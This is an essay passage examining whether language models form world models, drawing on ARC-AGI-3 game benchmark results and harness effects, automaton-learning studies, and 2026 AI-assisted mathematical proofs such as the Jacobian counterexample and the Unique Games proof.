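Comparing models with people can also weaken a case against models. In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, welcomes the Apple study but concedes that many people also make mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replies that we invented computers to do such tedious work. That is a reasonable complaint about a product, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the understanding of the puzzle that those people have.

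If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may have a general method, or its training may have included the same kind of change. The second explanation becomes more likely over time. *GSM-Symbolic* has been public since 2024, so the training data of a model released in 2026 probably includes most ways of rewording a grade-school math problem. Changes of rule, such as doing arithmetic in a different number base, are harder to anticipate, but tests can use only a limited number of bases.

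A fair comparison with people also requires matching conditions. People solving a Tower of Hanoi usually have the disks in front of them, whereas a model without tools has only its own list of moves. If people may use pencil and paper, the model should be able to write out its intermediate steps, and a model that may run code should be compared with programmers who can also run it. Practice is the hardest condition to match, because language models are trained on more worked solutions than any person has read but lack people's childhood experience of stacking objects.

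## Performance in unfamiliar games

The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, come with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to discover both by playing. The games are a more direct test of whether a system can build a model of something new to it than altered puzzles are, because those usually come with an explanation of the new rule.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 such games that its developers made. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

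The player learns only by acting, so it has to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The developers tried to prevent general knowledge from helping, so the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and green doesn't mean "go". The games rely only on basic ideas such as symmetry, gravity and the persistence of objects.

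The developers also wanted the games to differ from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. To rule out luck, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed a higher rate for tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

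### Scoring a player against people

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the developers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, they ranked the people who finished it by the number of actions they had used. The human baseline is the upper median, which is the third-best result when four or five people finished. If a player uses *a* actions and the baseline is *h*, then

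level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]².

A player who matches the baseline scores 100% on the level. One who needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one who needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

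Counting actions favours a player who quickly works out how the game behaves over one who tries everything blindly. A player can still earn a low score without much understanding. The winning program in a 2025 preview of the benchmark scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning to predict which actions would change the screen and using those predictions to guide a search.

A score of 100% is well above a typical person's score. The claim that "humans can solve every game" means that at least two out of ten testers solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

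### Why stored traces should not be enough

The designers' view of reasoning models is close to the imitation account. They think a model can master a field if its training covered the field well and a program could check its answers. They believe models still depend on training for specific tasks, though they now learn chains of reasoning for those tasks. They say human reasoning, by contrast, isn't limited by knowledge of a domain, but that claim is hard to reconcile with people's mistakes about soup and stoves.

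Two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, influenced the design of the new one. In their puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The official test puzzles were private, so a model couldn't have memorised them. But a developer could have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Few of the private puzzles would be really unfamiliar to a model trained on millions of similar ones.

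The designers believe that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it the colours only as numbers and didn't mention the benchmark. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. It had evidently already learned the format, but we can't tell from this how much the knowledge helped.

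ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for because only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 private ones are more difficult and share few mechanics with them. ARC Prize uses half of the private games to test commercial models and half for its competition. To discourage people from relying on scores from the public games, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from recalling their rules, but it can still learn from other games how to investigate new ones. The designers acknowledge this and warn that a developer could train a model on many lookalike games. A model that learned to explore this way would still have to work out the rules of each new game, so it could still build a world model as it plays.

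### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.50%. A model would get about that score if it finished only the tutorial of one five-level game out of 13, as efficiently as a human.

Scores also depend on the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with both.

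ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter scored 100%, the first perfect score by any model. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on the private games used for commercial models.

| Model | Tested or released in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
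| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%. Its score on ARC Prize's own list is 97.72%, so the list seems to include adapter results where they exist. The list still shows GPT-5.6's Standard score, 7.78%, so comparing that figure with 100% means comparing harnesses as well as models.

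### Right about the parts, wrong about the game

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 early replays of public games together with the models' reasoning. Its staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was that a model understood what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in a corner of the screen. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined these facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

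The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted moves on actions that would make sense only in those games. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout. The proxy account predicts this kind of mistake.

Winning a level didn't always mean that the model had understood it. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

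Opus tended to fail by settling on a theory too early and keeping it, while GPT-5.5 often failed because it couldn't settle on one. In the game ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 correctly noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

Some of this may be due to the harness. OpenAI later pointed out that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history would hold about 42 screens. A model that forgets why it favoured a theory might well keep reopening the question, as GPT-5.5 did. Forgetting old screens can't explain what happened in cd82, where Opus had learned both facts within six moves. (GPT-5.5's usual runs didn't return its reasoning, so ARC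 Prize used a special mode to draw it out, and its explanations may not fully reflect how it chose its moves.)

### What GPT-6 Astra wrote down

In September, ARC Prize reported from GPT-6 Astra's replays that the model invented a compact notation for each game as it played and used it in the notes it carried forward. In the game s5i5, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms. Astra recorded their current lengths, which point on the screen controlled which change, and an ordered plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another game, Astra noted the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

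Together, these notes contain the game's state, some of its rules and a plan. Opus had identified what two keys did in cd82, but Astra also recorded the order in which to use such actions and what they should achieve.

Researchers often can't tell whether a model's written reasoning affects its next action. There is some reason to think Astra's notes do, because the Standard harness discards its private reasoning after each move. Astra must then either get its earlier conclusions from its notes or work them out again from the visible history. A better test would be to change a note, for instance by recording the wrong length for a mechanism, and see whether Astra's next moves followed it. ARC Prize doesn't report such a test.

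ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code, using a harness from outside researchers. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added one for combat, one for the guards' patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Opus might have recovered in ka59 if it had checked its teleportation theory the same way.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The replays suggested that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that an AI system might solve the games but need far more exploration than people.

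A model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points, so one that uses few actions may still be inefficient in other ways. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $470 a game, while the testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. The testers also received $5 for every game they finished in a 90-minute session, so they had more reason to save time than actions. Astra's lead in action efficiency may therefore be partly due to how ARC Prize paid the testers. But Astra still had to work out the rules of each game, and it couldn't have done so well by guessing.

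### How much comes from memory

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, since it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. They ran it again on the 25 public games with two settings that OpenAI uses in its products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

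ARC Prize defended its official setup, saying that a standard approach without provider-specific settings allowed fair comparisons, The Decoder reported. In September, it began publishing both kinds of score. The adapter is arguably the fairer condition for comparing models with people, since no human tester forgot their own thoughts after each move. But the testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so results from a harness that supplies those tools are less comparable with theirs.

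Astra's results show how much memory can matter. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter. It made a large difference under the Standard harness, but Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps Astra reasoned in its visible replies when it had no private reasoning, and the harness kept those replies. At the low setting, some of the reasoning would have been private and therefore lost. If so, Standard scores depend heavily on whether a model's visible replies include the information it will need later.

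Better modelling of the games may therefore not explain the whole rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, because Astra may simply keep better notes. Comparing the models with memory switched on for both avoids much of that problem. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder private games. The setups weren't identical, but memory can hardly explain a difference of almost 60 points.

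A more elaborate harness can make up most of that difference without changing the model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against all events so far, and use it to plan. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Several other entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* use similar methods and score 99% or more on the same games. One of them, Retrodict, lets an agent act on a theory only if the theory reproduces the recorded history.

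These figures are somewhat inflated. The games are the easier, public ones, and when Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. A harness can also suit some games and not others. Researchers at Duke University built one using three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on other games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game Opus scored zero with or without it.

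Even so, Sol could evidently write correct rules for many of these games when the harness required it to write and test rules, but it rarely did so otherwise. Venhoff and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where base models could carry out many of the right steps but didn't use them at the right times. Astra may have learned to write and test rules without a harness requiring it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had expected the best ideas from harnesses to become part of commercial models, as written reasoning did.

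### Training on similar games

Astra may have learned this habit from practice on similar games. Companies had a little over five months between the launch and Astra's release to generate lookalike games and train on them, and the designers think this sort of training had already weakened the two earlier benchmarks. The timing of later results also fits this explanation, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reached 96% or more between early September and mid-November. But a general improvement at several companies at about the same time would produce the same pattern.

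ARC Prize's account of Astra includes no evidence about what games the model trained on, so the scores can't settle the matter. However, the use of private games limits what training on other games could achieve. A model that had practised on a million invented games might have learned to test each key in turn, look for a goal and check its predictions, but it still wouldn't know that the bucket in one private game has to face a certain way, or how the guards in another move.

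Practice might also have taught it the typical mechanics of such games, so it only had to recognise which ones were present. This is a narrower ability than building a model from nothing. Developers designed the games to avoid repeating mechanics, but built them all from the same short list of basic ideas, and a large enough training set could cover most combinations. A test that still required exploration but did not use the coloured grid would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

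OpenAI's other examples offer slight evidence that the ability isn't confined to one format. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel and has written rules, so it is much more familiar than ls20.

### How many models can do this

ARC Prize's list of results includes many models that do well on the earlier puzzles and very badly in the games.

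| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

DeepSeek's model improved only slightly from its score of 3.26% in September. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on both kinds of grid puzzle but are 70 points apart in the games. Inferring a rule from a few examples on a page is evidently not enough to succeed in the games, where the player must choose which examples to collect. The results also fit the designers' suspicion that training can densely cover the space of grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained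 from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

The low scores don't show that smaller or open models can't play. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), an agent based on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested its hypotheses with short runs of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files it could consult later.

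Frieder trained no weights on the test games, although one selected submission loaded weights from reinforcement learning after six hours of play. The title refers to Frieder's conclusion that the result came from many design and training choices rather than any single component. The agent's record of ruled-out ideas directly addresses the spring failures, in which models returned to theories that the evidence had already contradicted.

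The winner of the competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system that others can download and run offline. A good harness therefore seems to bring much of this ability within reach of open models. What the leading commercial models add is the ability to do it with far less help, though even they depend on an adapter to remember their reasoning. (The competition's $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.)

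### Hidden automata

The pictures in ARC-AGI-3 may have made the games harder for the early models, because the models associated them with Tetris and Breakout. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested discovery without pictures. Their agents had to identify a hidden deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as it reads a string of symbols, then accepts or rejects the string.

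In the cup game, for example, the symbols are the three possible swaps, and the machine accepts a sequence if the ball starts and ends under A. The machine needs three states for the ordinary game, one for each position of the ball. If it ignores every third swap, it needs nine, because it must also track its place in each group of three swaps.

An agent can either ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, such as A-B followed by B-C (a membership query), or propose a complete machine and ask whether it is the right one (an equivalence query). The researchers could make the task harder by adding states, and could count the questions an agent needed.

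Performance fell sharply as the automata grew. Reasoning models did much better than other models, but they too chose uninformative questions, failed to combine the answers they received, and proposed automata that didn't fit the evidence. Menaged and colleagues conclude that the agents could sometimes make real discoveries but were far less reliable and efficient than classic algorithms.

The best known of these algorithms is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It keeps a table of strings and possible continuations, and uses membership queries to fill in whether the machine accepts each combination. If two strings have the same results for every continuation tried so far, L* provisionally treats them as leading to the same state. Vafa's compression and distinction tests use the same idea. When L* proposes a wrong machine, it takes a string that the proposed machine misclassifies and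 uses it to find a distinction it had missed. Each correction adds at least one state, so L* needs at most nine proposals for the nine-state cup game.

L* is a demanding standard because it is designed only to learn automata and stores every answer it receives. Most people would probably do badly on large automata too. The study dates from June, more than two months before GPT-6 Astra, so its results may not hold for the newest models.

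Success in games and failure on large automata could also be compatible. Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a kind of automaton, and the developers map parts of the games as graphs of states. But a game has far too many states to learn one at a time, so a player succeeds by finding rules about objects, such as "this key rotates the bucket", that cover thousands of states at once. An automaton may have no such rules, so a model could be good at discovering the rules that people build into games and still be poor at mapping an arbitrary structure.

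A language model that can run code could find the automaton more easily, because textbooks describe L* and it could write a program to carry out the algorithm and make the queries. It would then have a perfect model of an unfamiliar machine, built using a method it had learned from text.

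## What new mathematical results show

Famous open problems test whether a model trained on much of what mathematicians know about them can find answers that those mathematicians couldn't. The games in ARC-AGI-3 can't test this. A model that solves such a problem can't have recalled the answer, though it may have recalled the method. To judge what a model contributed, we need to know which ideas its solution took from the literature and how the model came to combine them.

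### Points one unit apart

Suppose we place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how quickly the largest possible number of such pairs grows with *n*.

An account from the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, explains that Erdős used a square grid with carefully chosen spacing to get more than

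*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and most mathematicians who worked on the problem tried to prove him right.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved his conjecture. The company's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, describes arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a positive number that stays fixed as *n* grows. The original proof didn't give an explicit value for δ, but any such value refutes the conjecture.

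The model's main tools came from algebraic number theory, a well-developed theory of number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Few people had thought to use it on this problem, although Erdős's grid had already turned the geometry into a question about numbers, since two points on a grid are a given distance apart when the squares of their horizontal and vertical gaps add up to a fixed total. Quanta Magazine calls the disproof innovative for bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and notes that people substantially improved on it within weeks.

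According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. Quanta Magazine describes a general-purpose reasoning model that solved the problem in one shot, so nobody seems to have steered it towards number theory.

### Three inputs with the same output

The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A formula's Jacobian determinant measures how much the formula stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, inputs that are close together give different outputs. The conjecture said that distant inputs must then give different outputs too, so that another formula of the same kind can undo the first.

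On a spiral staircase, neighbouring steps are above different parts of the floor, but two steps a full turn apart are above the same part. According to the conjecture, polynomial formulas can never behave like this across the whole of space.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a formula in three variables that does:

- first output: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
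- second output: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- third output: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

The formula is easy to check but was hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a formula could have terms up to degree 18. Roughly 1,300 coefficients must be zero for the determinant to be constant. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust in total, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

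Tao also gives an explanation that others worked out afterwards using old ideas. For example, we can write the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor, so multiplication sends three pairs of factors to the same cubic. But if the linear factor's root differs from the other two, a small change to the pair moves that root only slightly, and we can still tell which root it is. Nearby pairs therefore give different cubics, just as neighbouring steps are above different parts of the floor.

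A linear and a quadratic factor together have five coefficients, so the construction needs two conditions to reduce five dimensions to three. The first condition sets the resultant of the factors to one, where the resultant is a quantity that is zero exactly when the factors share a root. The second restricts which cubics may appear. With the right restriction, polynomials can, surprisingly, label all the remaining pairs with three ordinary coordinates. Only one of three possible types of restriction works, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

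The combination was therefore new, but we know much less about how the model arrived at it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the formula. Byrnes noted in July that the model's reasoning traces were unpublished, which left mathematicians somewhat puzzled. The model may have reached the formula by thinking about factorising cubics, or by a quite different route.

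### A new code for unique games

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns equations such as

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 4 (mod *p*),

where "mod *p*" means that numbers start again from zero after *p* − 1, much as hours do on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, they are easy to solve. We choose a value for one variable, and each equation then determines the next. If only 99% of them can hold at once, the chain may pass through a bad equation and go wrong from there. The conjecture says that, when *p* is large enough, it is then NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1% of the equations. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

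In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model on 6 October, including a proof that also came in a version for the proof checker Lean. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, and told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

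A code here is a way of writing a message with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can show whether someone has tampered with it. Proofs that approximation is hard often take a problem already known to be hard and encode pieces of it this way. The strength of the result depends largely on the code. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither of the well-known candidates, the long code and the short code.

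By the end of the month she had studied the proof with Khot, other experts and GPT-6 Astra, and she described it much more calmly. In a talk abstract that Aaronson (2026) posted in *Podcast about the Topic*, she called the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code, a classical code, records whether the sum of each possible selection of the message's bits is odd or even. The proof therefore followed a familiar general strategy but used a new code related to a familiar one.

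People were also making progress by designing codes. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two students proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, using a new code they designed. They posted their paper on 14 September, three days after Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof, so the model is unlikely to have got its main idea from their paper. The timing also suggests that experts already considered a better code a promising goal.

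Most of what we know about the model's work on the problem is second-hand. Aaronson heard that OpenAI had tried its latest internal model on about 4,000 problems, and that each solved problem took about three hours of computing at the level of its Pro product. The model solved roughly one in ten. Fortnow (2026) points out in *OpenAI Math Collection* that the manuscripts were at different stages of checking, and 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error and patched 14 more. The Unique Games proof is more reliable because a program has checked it.

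### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof checker and its main library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

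This result is less useful for judging what a model can do alone, because an expert guided the work for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The new ideas are also hard to identify. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code.

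### New results and new theories

Byrnes considers such results small additions to human mathematics. A teenager who starts with a first course in number theory may need many years to understand the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics. But an expert who reads an AI proof, he argues, learns something new in roughly the way that we learn a stranger's name. The expert either already has the concepts needed to follow the proof or can learn them from textbooks that people have written.

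He was thinking mainly of the unit distance result, which fits his description well because mathematicians could hardly have improved on it so quickly if it had required a new theory. The Jacobian counterexample fits too, since Tao could explain it the day after the announcement with factorisation and some careful algebra.

The Unique Games proof is harder to classify. Several of the world's leading experts needed weeks to understand it, even with an AI model's help. But they spent some of that time deciphering the paper, which Aaronson quotes Moshkovitz as calling "horribly written", with irrelevant citations and key claims scattered throughout. Familiar ideas can take as long to understand as new ones when they are explained badly. Moshkovitz eventually planned to explain the construction in the second half of a two-hour talk, to listeners who knew the field. Those listeners would have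 to learn much more than a name, but far less than the Langlands programme.

The Riemann proof appeared four months after Byrnes wrote. We can't yet tell whether it fits his argument, because nobody has read and understood all 17 million lines of its code. The code may contain a new theory, or an enormous number of familiar steps.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected to his standard, arguing that most mathematical discoveries have a small kernel of insight that rearranges known concepts around a problem. If so, an AI result made of known parts is no less original than most human work. The theorists' blog Computational Complexity (2026) jokingly makes the same point by judging a mostly human solution to a different problem the way people judge AI solutions. The blog notes that the ideas already existed, but the right combination was hard to find and used algebraic number theory, which isn't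 a standard tool in that field. People had said much the same about the unit distance disproof a few weeks earlier.

The commenter's description fits the unit distance and Jacobian results very well, and fits Unique Games if we count the new code as the kernel. But it is weak because it can fit almost any discovery, since even the strangest new object has some older parts. Byrnes replied that the commenter was describing only small amounts of novelty. Over about 200 years, many small steps took number theory from almost nothing to the Langlands programme, and he sees no sign that a language model has made comparable progress by itself.

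These two views are compatible because the commenter describes a typical step, while Byrnes describes the combined result of a great many steps. The three results show that models can take steps large enough to make a mathematician's reputation, but not whether a model could take hundreds in a row, each building on concepts it had introduced itself.

Neither view directly establishes whether language models have world models. A large stock of reasoning proxies might help a model choose which old technique to try on a new problem. But it is hard to find a formula that satisfies 1,300 equations by producing steps that merely look right. Some part of the process, whether the network, its written notes or any programs it ran, had to respond to the problem's actual structure. Without the traces, we can't say how the work was divided among them.

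### Who asks the question

The sociologist Harry Collins doesn't think success in mathematics counts against his doubts about AI. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he grants that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, where the rules are fixed or someone has already cleaned the data. They may even find things that people can't, because they can work faster and for longer. His examples of closed domains include chess, Go, mathematical problems and parts of molecular biology, such as predicting how proteins fold.

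In frontier science, by contrast, researchers have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins argues that they do this as members of a community that develops its own language. He locates human intelligence in such groups rather than in individual brains, much as English exists in a society of speakers and no individual controls how it changes. He says language models imitate members of these groups very well but don't take part in the practical work that produces new language.

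All three problems fit his idea of a closed domain. People, not the models, had chosen each problem and stated it precisely years or decades earlier, and everyone agreed on what a solution would be.

The Unique Games proof challenges the claim about language more strongly. A model produced a construction that the field had no name for, and people then found words for it. Collins could say this supports him, because the construction became part of the field's language only when Moshkovitz and others worked out what it was. But they did so partly by questioning GPT-6 Astra, which collected the relevant claims from across the paper for Moshkovitz. Astra had also invented compact notations for unfamiliar games and used them in its own notes. These notations are a modest kind of new language, though no community had to accept them. On this evidence, judging which new terms other people will need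 may be harder for a model than inventing them.

### Why mathematics is a special case

Mathematics suits both kinds of training unusually well. Textbooks, papers and worked solutions are full of written reasoning, so a model can learn from them how mathematicians approach problems. Many answers are also easy to check, which helps with RLVR. Byrnes expects language models to do best in fields that have both, and gives debugging software as another example. He thinks it is still an open question whether a model trained only with checkable rewards could get far in a field that people have never written about.

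Checking matters as much when a model is used as when it is trained. If a model solves one open problem in ten and a program can pick out the correct proofs, the nine failures waste only computing time. A doctor can't try ten treatments on a patient and keep the one that worked. A laboratory can test ten proposed materials, but may need months to do it. The same model could therefore look brilliant in mathematics and unreliable in other fields, even if its proposals are just as good there.

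A model can reach a right answer by a wrong method, but a formal proof that passes Lean can't depend on an invalid step, because Lean checks every one. The model may still have found the proof through guesses it couldn't justify, as people often do, but the finished proof doesn't depend on them.

Researchers also choose which problems to try, and we hear mostly about the successes. Aaronson points out that OpenAI's October list didn't include a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous question in his field, and doubts that this was for lack of trying. The solved problems may be the ones that existing methods came closest to solving. If so, the results are impressive evidence of how well models use human mathematics, but weaker evidence of what they could do on problems that require going beyond it.

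### Relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test in physics, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because many of the parts of general relativity already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. General relativity was a new conception of space and time, though the commenter on Byrnes's essay could also call it a rearrangement of these parts. A model that passed the test would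 have taken a much larger conceptual step than any of the three mathematical results required.

A pass would be consistent with the view that models learn from recorded reasoning, since physicists had described their methods at length before 1911. It would show that such records can be enough to get well beyond what their authors knew. It would not fully answer Collins's objection, because the examiners already know which theory they want, whereas physicists in 1915 had to decide whether Einstein's was any good.

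The wording of the question would matter a great deal. Asking for a theory in which matter curves space would reveal much of the answer, while asking only whether anything is wrong with physics may get a sensible reply about atoms or radiation instead of gravity. The researchers would also have to keep later knowledge out of the training data, since a modern preface to an old book could reveal the theory.

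A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1912 than current models are trained on, so the model might be too weak. Researchers could train a second model on an equally small amount of modern text, with relativity removed, and compare how well both models solve ordinary physics problems. If both solved these but neither found the theory, a lack of general ability would be a less likely explanation.

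In the 1980s, some people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins objects that BACON received data that already fitted the laws, while Kepler had to work out which observations to trust. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained also had clean data, but it still did not arrive at Newton's law.

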